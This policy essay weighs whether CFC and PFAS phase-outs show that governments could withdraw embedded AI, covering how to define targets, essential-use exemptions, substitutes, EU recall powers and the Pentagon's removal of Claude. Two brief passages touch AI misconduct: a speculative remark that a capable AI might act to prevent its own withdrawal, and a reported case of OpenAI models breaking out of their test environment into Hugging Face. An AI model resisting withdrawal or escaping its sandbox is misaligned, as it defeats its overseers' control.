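# Why chemical phase-out precedents may not transfer to withdrawing embedded AI

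## How a chemical phase-out works and what withdrawing AI would mean

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that were used from the 1930s on to cool refrigerators and cars, propel aerosol sprays, expand insulating foam and clean electronic parts. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production, and in 1990 they agreed to end it, which they have now almost done. The world had relied heavily on CFCs, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy cite their phase-out, along with that of leaded petrol, as grounds for thinking that AI could also be withdrawn if it proved dangerous. Whether these cases support that view depends on why the phase-outs succeeded and how far the same conditions apply to AI.

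A phase-out is a scheduled reduction of a product's manufacture, sale or use to zero, or to a few permitted uses. The schedule matters because a widely used product leaves two things behind when production stops. The first is the installed stock, the quantity already in use or storage, such as the CFCs sealed inside working refrigerators. The second is the machines, habits and jobs that people have arranged around the product. AI is embedded in this second sense when organisations have built it into their software, procedures and staffing, so removing it means changing those too. A hospital that has cut its rota of radiologists because a program reads the scans can switch the program off immediately, but rehiring the radiologists would take much longer.

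### The CFC phase-out, step by step

The case against CFCs began as a hypothesis, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released, around a billion pounds, were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where reactions free their chlorine, and the chlorine turns ozone into oxygen (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Because chlorine is a catalyst, the reaction doesn't use it up, and one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The manufacturers had not been careless in the ordinary sense. Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that CFCs had passed all the usual industrial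 tests, but no one had thought to check for effects thirty miles up.

Spray cans were the first major use of CFCs to be cut back. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other consumer brands followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the US government banned all but essential ones. According to DuPont, the largest producer, world CFC output fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosol use. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1982 and 1983 that ozone depletion would come to 2–4%, down from earlier estimates of 10–15%, and the pressure for wider limits faded.

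In 1985, a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every southern spring. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), an essay on the history of the Montreal Protocol, adds that the team had at first suspected its instruments, and that NASA satellites had recorded the thinning for years but quality-control software had marked the readings as errors. No model had predicted a loss so fast or so large. Scientists still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was the cause when governments signed the Protocol, which limits CFCs, in September 1987. Proof came just afterwards, when research aircraft over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the ozone-destroying reaction. In March 1988 a scientific body, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere,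 and by up to 6% in winter. Governments therefore agreed to the first cuts knowing the loss and its likely cause, and agreed to the complete phase-out only after the cause was established.

A reduction schedule needs a quantity to reduce, and the industry had already compiled figures for CFC production. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) gave the yearly output of the two main CFCs back to 1931, with a list of the reporting companies and a letter from the accountants. Quantities under the Montreal Protocol are measured in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. In 1987 the treaty's members agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In London in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States then brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. In a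 2026 essay on what climate negotiators can learn from the treaty, Jehn attributes much of its success to unambitious first targets, strict monitoring, and regular meetings at which members could tighten the limits.

Some countries might have preferred to stay out of the treaty and go on producing CFCs. Members therefore restricted trade with non-members, both in the chemicals and in products containing them or made with them, so an outsider risked losing both its supply of CFCs and its export markets. The threat grew as more producing countries joined. It was not enough to persuade poorer countries, which thought it unfair to pay for damage they had not done when industrialised countries were using more than 80% of the world's CFCs. The London meeting in 1990 set up a Multilateral Fund to help pay for their changeover. By 2023 the fund had paid out over $4 billion, and China, which was sceptical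 at first, had become one of its main beneficiaries and one of the countries that kept most reliably to the schedule. *Lessons from Ozone* credits the fund with more of the treaty's success than any other provision. The fund may well have done the most to spread the treaty to the whole world, but it cannot explain why the main producing countries signed in 1987, three years before it was set up.

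The treaty also let some uses continue through essential-use exemptions, which permit a banned product where society needs its function and no feasible alternative exists. Jehn describes how American farmers who sterilised their soil with methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying chemical, lobbied to widen the test from essential need to "significant market disruption". They won several more years of use, although research had already indicated that they could replace the chemical fairly easily. Emissions also continued after legal production ended, because old refrigerators leaked and some factories made CFC-11 illegally. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

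### DuPont's change of position

Maxwell and Briscoe do not think diplomacy and science would have produced this treaty if DuPont had not changed sides. DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs reportedly made up only 3% of its sales, which would explain why the company could afford to lose them. That figure comes from *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post on lessons for AI from past bans, which quotes it from an article on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe do not give this share, so it lacks scholarly confirmation, but it is plausible. The Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, put the market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. A quarter of that is a little under $700 million, or 3% of sales for a company that sells about $22 billion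 a year, and DuPont was if anything larger.

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for a decade. In 1975 it pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", helped pay for the research, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its spokesmen warned that CFCs supported $8 billion of business a year and 200,000 American jobs. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to extend the limits beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise a trade association to fight the plan.

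The economics of the CFC business had changed. The collapse of the aerosol market had left American producers with idle plant, and CFC prices had at best kept pace with inflation for more than ten years. DuPont knew of possible replacements. Dialogue Earth reports that it identified one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, and Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending on substitutes in the late 1970s at some $70 million. But DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal, and DuPont shelved the work in the early 1980s. A worldwide limit on CFCs would remove that obstacle. DuPont could then sell specialised chemicals that only a few large firms knew how to make, instead of a cheap commodity with thin margins. Its customers could afford the higher price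 because the coolant was a very small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC output would deplete the ozone layer significantly under almost every scenario. In September the company backed an international limit, and by Falkner's account it broke the industry's united front on its own. It did not yet want a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The campaign group Greenpeace quotes the letter in its hostile case study *Du Pont*. The Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

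DuPont's officials said this decision was based on the science, and one of them told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial side all week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this. They think the company had made its commercial choice in 1986 and the new findings only sped it up. The dates partly support both accounts, because DuPont acted within days of the panel's report but already expected to profit from doing so.

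### Six conditions

The CFC phase-out met six conditions. First, governments could identify the target, since a CFC has a chemical formula and a laboratory can test for it. Second, a substitute was within reach. By 1986 the industry conceded that it could develop one in about five years. Third, scientists could trace the harm to the product. Fourth, there were few producers. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a count of eighteen companies making most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. Fifth, opponents could be won over, DuPont by a new market and the poorer countries by the fund. Sixth, the product could not act to prevent its own withdrawal. Companies lobbied for Freon, but the chemical could not copy itself to another warehouse or persuade its owner to keep it. Writers on the ozone treaty have no reason to mention this last condition because every chemical meets it, but a capable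 AI system might not.

Not all of these conditions were fully met when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The substitutes were unproven and the cause of the ozone hole was in dispute, so a phase-out can succeed even if one condition is only partly met. But the conditions also depend on one another. DuPont supported the treaty because it had a substitute to sell. Without that prospect, it would have been a determined opponent with a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. A product without a substitute may therefore also lack producers who can be persuaded to support its withdrawal.

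### Three levels of withdrawal

"Withdrawing AI" can mean at least three things, and the conditions apply differently to each. Withdrawing one model means ending its use while other models stay available. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot (paying users soon got GPT-4o back). The successor in such a case is often close to a drop-in substitute, a replacement that does the same job in the same equipment or workflow with little redesign. Withdrawing a kind of use means ending AI in one application while other uses continue, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition.

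Withdrawing general-purpose AI means ending all use of models above some level of capability. No government has tried this. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to a plan, proposing that one international body have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would not be affected. The proposal would stop new models from being trained above the limit, but it would not require anyone to give up existing models, so those would stay in use.

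The American ban on CFC aerosols ended one kind of use, but within about ten years growth in other uses had cancelled the gain. CFCs did the same damage whether they escaped from a spray can or a refrigerator, so a limit on total tonnage made sense. For AI, however, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators target uses. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and the risks of these uses have little in common. What the uses share, such as the model's size or training computation, doesn't predict harm well. The argument for targeting uses is strong where the harm lies in the use, but weaker against the fear behind MAGIC, that very capable systems might be dangerous in any use.

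### Who makes the comparison, and for what

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos in 2019. He made the comparison again in 2020, warning that AI in health care, if done badly, could resemble asbestos, which builders used for decades before its harm was apparent (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). He supported the warning with an example of how image software can fail in ways its users would never guess. After students at MIT changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, a Google program identified it as guacamole with complete certainty.

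*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, takes up Zittrain's comparison and adds PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in raincoats and food packaging. DuPont's toxicologists saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the findings, so public science caught up only after the chemicals had spread. The essay is mainly about harm that builds up from small doses. A program that ranks certain job applicants a little lower every time does as much damage as one that rejects an applicant outright, but the damage is harder to see. The essay proposes better measurement and more open decisions about risk, not a phase-out. It also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the list of chemicals to regulate is more or less finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor change to one can alter how safe it is. Limits on systems that produce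 text and images also raise questions of free expression that limits on industrial chemicals do not. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* makes a related comparison to plastics, which it describes as too interwoven with daily life to remove, and urges governments to regulate AI before the same is true of it.

The MAGIC proposal treats chemical phase-outs as encouraging, while these writers treat them as a warning. It cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for the institution it proposes. A footnote adds that after governments restricted leaded petrol, unleaded petrol overtook it despite starting as the weaker competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues infer that countries facing comparable dangers have managed to act together, but they say they leave aside the political feasibility of a moratorium. That omission is awkward, because the main reason to cite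 the CFC case would be as evidence of political feasibility.

The lesson drawn from chemical phase-outs depends heavily on which substance a writer picks. Those who want to warn pick asbestos, PFAS and plastics, which are still in walls, water and bloodstreams, while those who want to encourage pick CFCs and leaded petrol, which are nearly gone. All five were useful, widespread and harmful, so we can't use those features to tell which group AI belongs to.

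### How an argument from precedent fails

People who argue from precedent reason roughly that if an earlier case ended well, a present case with the same features can too. The argument fails if the earlier success depended on another feature that the present case lacks. This happened with the Montreal Protocol, which many people took as the model for a climate treaty. The problems looked alike, with invisible gases, worldwide harm and a need for every large country to join. Yet the United States joined the Montreal Protocol and stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference to each treaty's perceived costs and benefits for the country. He told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that Montreal was "a great bargain" for the United States and Kyoto a terrible one. In a reply, the legal scholar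 Daniel Magraw objected both to the reliance on cost-benefit analysis and to the comparison itself, which he thought played down how different the two problems are.

Maxwell and Briscoe pointed out in 1997 that the cost of giving up CFCs was spread thinly over many user industries, whereas the cost of preventing climate change would fall heavily on a few. Jehn adds that a chemical company could drop CFCs and still have plenty to sell, while an oil company has almost nothing to sell without oil. Trade measures also work less well for fossil carbon because it goes into nearly everything that countries trade, so there is no narrow class of goods to restrict.

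A reader's comment under *What does it take to ban a thing?* makes the same kind of objection about AI, arguing that CFC producers could turn to alternatives that earned them a reasonable profit, while AI has no such alternatives. If that is right, AI companies are in the position of the oil companies rather than DuPont. Of the three levels of withdrawal, the objection applies only to withdrawing general-purpose AI, which is also the only level at which anyone has relied on the CFC precedent. A developer that withdraws one model usually has another to sell, and a developer that loses one kind of use keeps its remaining customers.

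A precedent can still be useful when the two cases differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found the comparison quite useful even though everyone agrees it is imperfect. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. And it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such control, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead could meet a similar response. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike, and a difference can itself be the lesson. Hatz notes that copying a policy from one field to the other does require close similarity.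 Predicting that the policy will work requires it too. The claim that governments could withdraw general-purpose AI because they withdrew CFCs is such a prediction, so it depends on whether the six conditions are met.

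## Deciding what exactly to withdraw

A government that bans a CFC knows exactly what it is banning. CFC-12 has one carbon atom, two chlorine atoms and two fluorine atoms, and its number in the chemists' international registry is 75-71-8, whatever brand name is on the cylinder. If a customs officer doubts the label, a laboratory can check the contents with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its components. The original Montreal Protocol listed five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires, and limited each country's production and consumption of them. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records without visiting users. The limits applied only to the listed chemicals, and in 1990 the members had to add ten more CFCs and two solvents.

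AI has no such registry. A government could specify which AI to withdraw by model, training compute, capability or use, but each method fails in a different way.

### Four ways to name an AI system

Naming the model to be withdrawn works well if its developer cooperates, because the developer knows which files to switch off, but it works badly if the company wants to keep selling. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Dozens of other American cities had contracts with the company, and in 2023 another police-technology firm acquired its intellectual property and kept versions of the software running.

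A product sometimes changes but keeps its name. Epic, a medical-records company, supplied several hundred American hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After outside investigators found flaws in it, Epic released a second version that used different data and predicted a different variable. A ban on "the Epic sepsis model" could reasonably cover both versions or only the first.

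A regulator could instead identify the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, but this would be too exact to be much use. A hash, a short digital fingerprint, identifies such a file as exactly as a registry number identifies a molecule. A few minutes of further training will alter the numbers slightly and change the hash, while the model behaves almost as it did before.

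A regulator can check training computation before a model exists, because a developer has to arrange for the computers in advance. MAGIC's limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and under the EU's AI Act a model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that better algorithms and model designs can raise performance without more chips, so AI has no controllable ingredient comparable to enriched uranium. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today will take an eighth of that in three years, which is below the limit. The regulator can lower the limit to keep up, but a lower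 limit covers more developers and more models that do nothing dangerous.

Capability is the criterion closest to what people fear. A law might cover any model that can break into a well-defended computer network, however its developer trained it. But a test can only show that a model has this capability, not rule it out. If a chromatograph finds no CFC in a sample, the sample contains none above the instrument's detection limit, whereas a model that fails a test may still succeed with better instructions, extra software tools or more time.

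Even developers can be surprised by what their models do. Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 and took it down three days later, after users found that it would invent scientific papers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A ban based on capability therefore works only if someone finds the capability and reports it.

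The remaining option is to ban a particular use, as San Francisco did with face recognition. This is simplest when the software does only one thing. With a general-purpose model, officials can't identify the banned use by examining the model file or how it was trained, and a developer that sells access to other businesses may never learn what they do with it. The rule then has to apply to the users, so officials have to inspect every landlord, employer or police force that might be breaking it, rather than a few developers.

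A regulator could combine these methods by using training computation to decide which models to test, using the tests to decide which are too dangerous, and then naming those models in the withdrawal order. This would address many of the gaps, but a developer could still retrain a withdrawn model under a new name, and the regulator would have to test it again.

### Why general-purpose technologies attract exemptions

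Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. Factories first used it to replace steam engines, and only later redesigned their buildings and machines around it. AI Frontiers classifies AI as general-purpose but excludes nuclear technology, noting that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

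A general-purpose technology like AI leads to more exemptions, partly because more users can ask for them. The list of uses is also never complete, because the industries that adopt the technology keep inventing new ones after the government has written the rule. CFCs had many uses too, but most fell into a few categories that a committee could review.

Exempting some uses of an AI model also leaves more in place than exempting some uses of a chemical. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that in 2012 the Montreal Protocol's members let Russia keep using one chemical, CFC-113, only for aerospace. Members grant such exemptions in tonnes, and sales for other uses stay banned. An exemption for an AI model keeps the whole model, along with the computers and staff needed to run it, so people could immediately use it for other work. A government that exempted a few uses would therefore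 have to control access to the model request by request to prevent all the others.

### The essential-use test

The members of the Montreal Protocol settled their rules for exemptions in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. A use had to meet two criteria to qualify as essential:

1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, which includes cultural and intellectual life.
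2. There are no technically and economically feasible alternatives that are acceptable for the environment and health.

Two further conditions applied before anyone could make more of the chemical for an essential use. Users had to have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks had to be too small or too poor in quality. It was up to the country that wanted the exemption to nominate the use months before the members' yearly meeting. A technical panel then advised on the quantity, the duration and the steps needed to find an alternative. The panel also had to review earlier exemptions and identify any that no longer qualified. Asthma inhalers, for example, could keep using CFCs only until acceptable alternatives became available.

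In 2019 EU governments asked the European Commission for a plan to end all non-essential uses of PFAS, and scientists led by Ian Cousins published a paper on how to apply the Montreal test to these chemicals. The Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) keeps both criteria but spells out their terms. "Necessary for health or safety" includes preventing and treating illness, and "critical for the functioning of society" includes energy supply, scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage. An acceptable alternative must be safer and perform well enough for society, even if it performs less well than the original. The Commission applies the test to what the chemical does in a particular setting, so a substance might be essential in a surgeon's lamp but not in a household lamp. A company's or consumer's own view that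 the use is essential does not count. The Commission also recommends time limits in most cases. The guidelines have no legal force until legislators write them into a particular law.

Suppose a government withdrew a general-purpose model that a hospital uses to write up consultations and an agency uses to write advertising copy. The advertising copy fails the first criterion, however much the agency depends on the model. The hospital notes are harder to judge, because doctors need records to treat patients. But the Commission's approach depends on what the model contributes to those records, which is mostly saved typing. Doctors who can still write their own notes have an acceptable alternative, so the use fails the second criterion. A hospital that has since shortened its appointments because the model writes the notes could argue that it no longer has an acceptable alternative, so its greater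 reliance on the model would strengthen its claim to an exemption.

Whether software repair is essential depends on what the software does. Repairing the program that balances a power grid helps keep an essential service running, while repairing a mobile game does not. The Commission similarly distinguishes between a chemical that keeps an aircraft's engine safe and one that only decorates its seats. An inspector can see where a chemical is used in an aircraft, but to the company running the model, repairs to the grid program and the game may both look like requests to fix a few lines of code.

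Applied strictly to AI, the Montreal condition about stocks would stop new models while leaving the old ones in place, much as MAGIC would. Essential users of CFCs eventually need new production because stocks run out, but running a model does not use it up. An existing model could serve the essential uses for as long as it was good enough, so there would be little reason to let anyone train another.

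The result also depends on what the government withdraws. If it withdraws one model, almost no use would qualify, because a rival model is usually an acceptable alternative. If it withdraws general-purpose AI, the alternatives are people and narrower software, so very many users could make a reasonable case.

### PFAS as a broad chemical target

Chemical targets are often less clearly defined than the example of CFCs suggests. Manufacturers use PFAS, which repel water and grease and withstand heat, in pans, cosmetics, firefighting foam, medical devices and computer chips. The European Court of Auditors reports in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) that about 10,000 PFAS exist and that companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. The law firm CMS writes in *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* that a proposed EU ban would cover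 about 14,000.

A ban this broad cannot rely on a list of substances. The National Law Review reports that the proposal instead uses a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Roughly, a substance is a PFAS if it contains at least one carbon atom of a certain kind with fluorine in place of hydrogen. The definition covers molecules that nobody has made yet, so a manufacturer can't escape the ban by switching to a closely related chemical. It also covers HFC-134a, DuPont's replacement for CFCs. A chemist can tell from the formula alone whether a new substance belongs to the class, but an inspector has no comparable way to tell from a file of model weights whether a model is dangerous. PFAS are therefore easier to define than dangerous models, even though their uses are as varied as those of a general-purpose technology.

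Exemptions are the hard part of the proposed PFAS ban. Five national authorities announced in 2021 that they would propose it, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has been assessing it since 2023. ECHA's risk committee found in March 2026 that the dangers justify restricting PFAS as a group, according to the law firm Linklaters, while a second committee weighed costs, alternatives and transition periods for each sector. Slides from ECHA (2026) list eight further sectors, including explosives, military equipment and printing, that the committees took into account but did not evaluate in detail. The second committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts that at almost five and a half years after the process began. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the committee supports restrictions and that legislation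 should follow in early 2027.

Meanwhile the EU has restricted PFAS in particular uses. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that limits on PFAS in food packaging took effect in August 2026. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks under the chemicals laws, so even the existing limits are only partly enforced.

PFAS are probably a closer match than CFCs for general-purpose AI, but they are a less encouraging precedent. The EU can define the class but has not yet banned it, and work on exemptions has taken far longer than a typical AI model stays current. GPT-4o, for example, was fifteen months old when OpenAI first removed it.

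### Narrow systems that organisations have dropped

Organisations do give up AI systems built for one purpose. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 times that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused an automated system. They also found that challenging a system already in place takes a lot of work and money.

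Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, some of them simple hand-written rules rather than AI. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places. The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order and not always all six:

- **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a crime-prediction program for more than a year before the public knew.
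- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home-care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed formula would do to their care.
- **Dissemination:** critics take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue:** the owner answers, often by denying the harm at first.
- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature keeps, repairs or ends the system.
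- **Death:** the owner moves away from the system, and people it harmed may seek redress. PredPol's sale to another firm belongs here.

Organisations dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a program that screened child-welfare calls. Court cases took years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to settle a case about an algorithm that cut disabled people's care budgets. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than systems that other procedures relied on.

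The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers looked for systems that someone had already campaigned against, using incident databases, news searches and experts' suggestions. They then favoured cases with plenty of public documents and stopped adding more once new cases yielded no new themes. Systems that nobody noticed, or that owners dropped quietly, were unlikely to be included. PredPol counts as abandoned because some police forces dropped it, even though others kept it. The 61 cancellations are even weaker evidence of the odds, because that study was designed to find cancellations and has no comparison group of systems that survived.

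Both studies show that organisations can withdraw a kind of use, at least locally and often without a new law. But they are weak evidence about general-purpose models. Johnson and colleagues warn that their account may not fit recent multi-purpose systems, and every relevant policy they found banned the use of a technology rather than its development.

### What the EU can withdraw

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines a ban on certain uses with powers over whole models. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans live face recognition by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack,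 so even this narrow ban needed exemptions. From 2 December 2026, the prohibitions will reportedly also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who have not consented.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping it from reaching the market, while recalling it means taking it back from people who already have it or disabling it for them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and order developers to reduce risks or take a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or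 even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

The Commission has made only modest use of these powers so far. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Stan, the office's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, give national authorities their own recall powers, but the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and, for AI inside products such as machinery, to August 2028.

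The EU could most easily recall a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could cut off every European customer at once. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data-protection authority objected to how it handled personal data, then restored the service after meeting the authority's demands. Recalling an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

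## Substitutes for a chemical and substitutes for an AI model

A government can withdraw a product much more easily when something else can do the same job. The easiest case is a drop-in substitute, such as a different brand of AA battery, which works without any change to the torch. Coolants and AI models are harder to replace because engineers design other parts of the system to suit them.

### What replaced CFCs

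Few CFC replacements were drop-in substitutes that worked in existing equipment without modification. DuPont's HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in most refrigerators and car air conditioners, boils at nearly the same temperature, so the machines could work on the same principle. But some of the oil that a compressor needs travels round the circuit with the coolant. The mineral oil used with CFC-12 doesn't mix with HFC-134a, so it can collect in the pipes instead of returning to the compressor. Manufacturers had to change to synthetic oils, and mechanics who converted older cars sometimes had to replace seals and hoses as well.

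Other industries stopped using this family of chemicals altogether. Most spray-can makers switched to propane and butane, which are cheap but flammable, so the filling plants needed fire protection. Electronics firms had used CFC-113 to wash residue off circuit boards. Some switched to water-based cleaning, and others to soldering materials that left little residue. The makers of asthma inhalers had to redesign the valves and reformulate the drugs, which took many years. Each industry found its own replacement for CFCs, and most had to change something else to make it work.

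According to *Lessons from Ozone*, DuPont spent years arguing that alternatives to CFCs were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont already knew how to make HFC-134a, and the treaty created a market for it, so the essay is only half right to conclude that the treaty made the impossible straightforward. A producer's denial that a substitute exists may only mean that nobody would buy one while the original is legal. Regulators should therefore treat such denials with suspicion and find out whether anyone already knows how to make a substitute.

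HFCs contain no chlorine, so they don't destroy ozone, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, fast enough to double in five to seven years. It was growing mainly because CFCs and their first substitutes, the HCFCs, had to be replaced and because the number of cooling appliances was rising, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Secretariat projected that, without new limits, HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050.

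In October 2016, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too. Industrialised countries must reduce them by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% by the mid-2040s. This is a phase-down rather than a phase-out, because 15–20% of the starting quantity can continue. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Some uses, including certain aviation fire-suppression systems, still have no good alternative. Inhaler makers switched from CFCs to HFCs and must now find another propellant that meets strict safety standards. For the countries on the latest schedule, the reductions that began with CFCs in 1987 will have taken sixty years.

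HFCs were still an improvement on CFCs, since HFC-134a warms the climate much less than the same weight of CFC-12. They became a climate problem because people went on to use huge quantities of them. The original treaty restricted chemicals based on their effect on ozone, so it gave producers no reason to avoid one that was bad for the climate. A rule aimed at one hazard of AI could have the same defect if developers complied by using systems that were dangerous in some other way.

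### Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department's replacement of Claude in 2026 is probably the largest removal of an embedded AI model so far. In late 2024 Claude, a family of models made by the American company Anthropic, became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run on the department's classified networks. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, but it and the department later disagreed over the terms. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products.

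Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The most important system that used Claude was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence on one map and helps officers choose and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates that the number had since grown to about 80,000. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

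Claude did only part of Maven's work. Computer-vision models, which developers train for narrow tasks such as spotting vehicles in drone video, found possible targets. Claude's language tools let officers ask questions in plain English, analyse documents and build assistants that used their own data. Claude also supported the slow process of deciding what intelligence to share with allies. An unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

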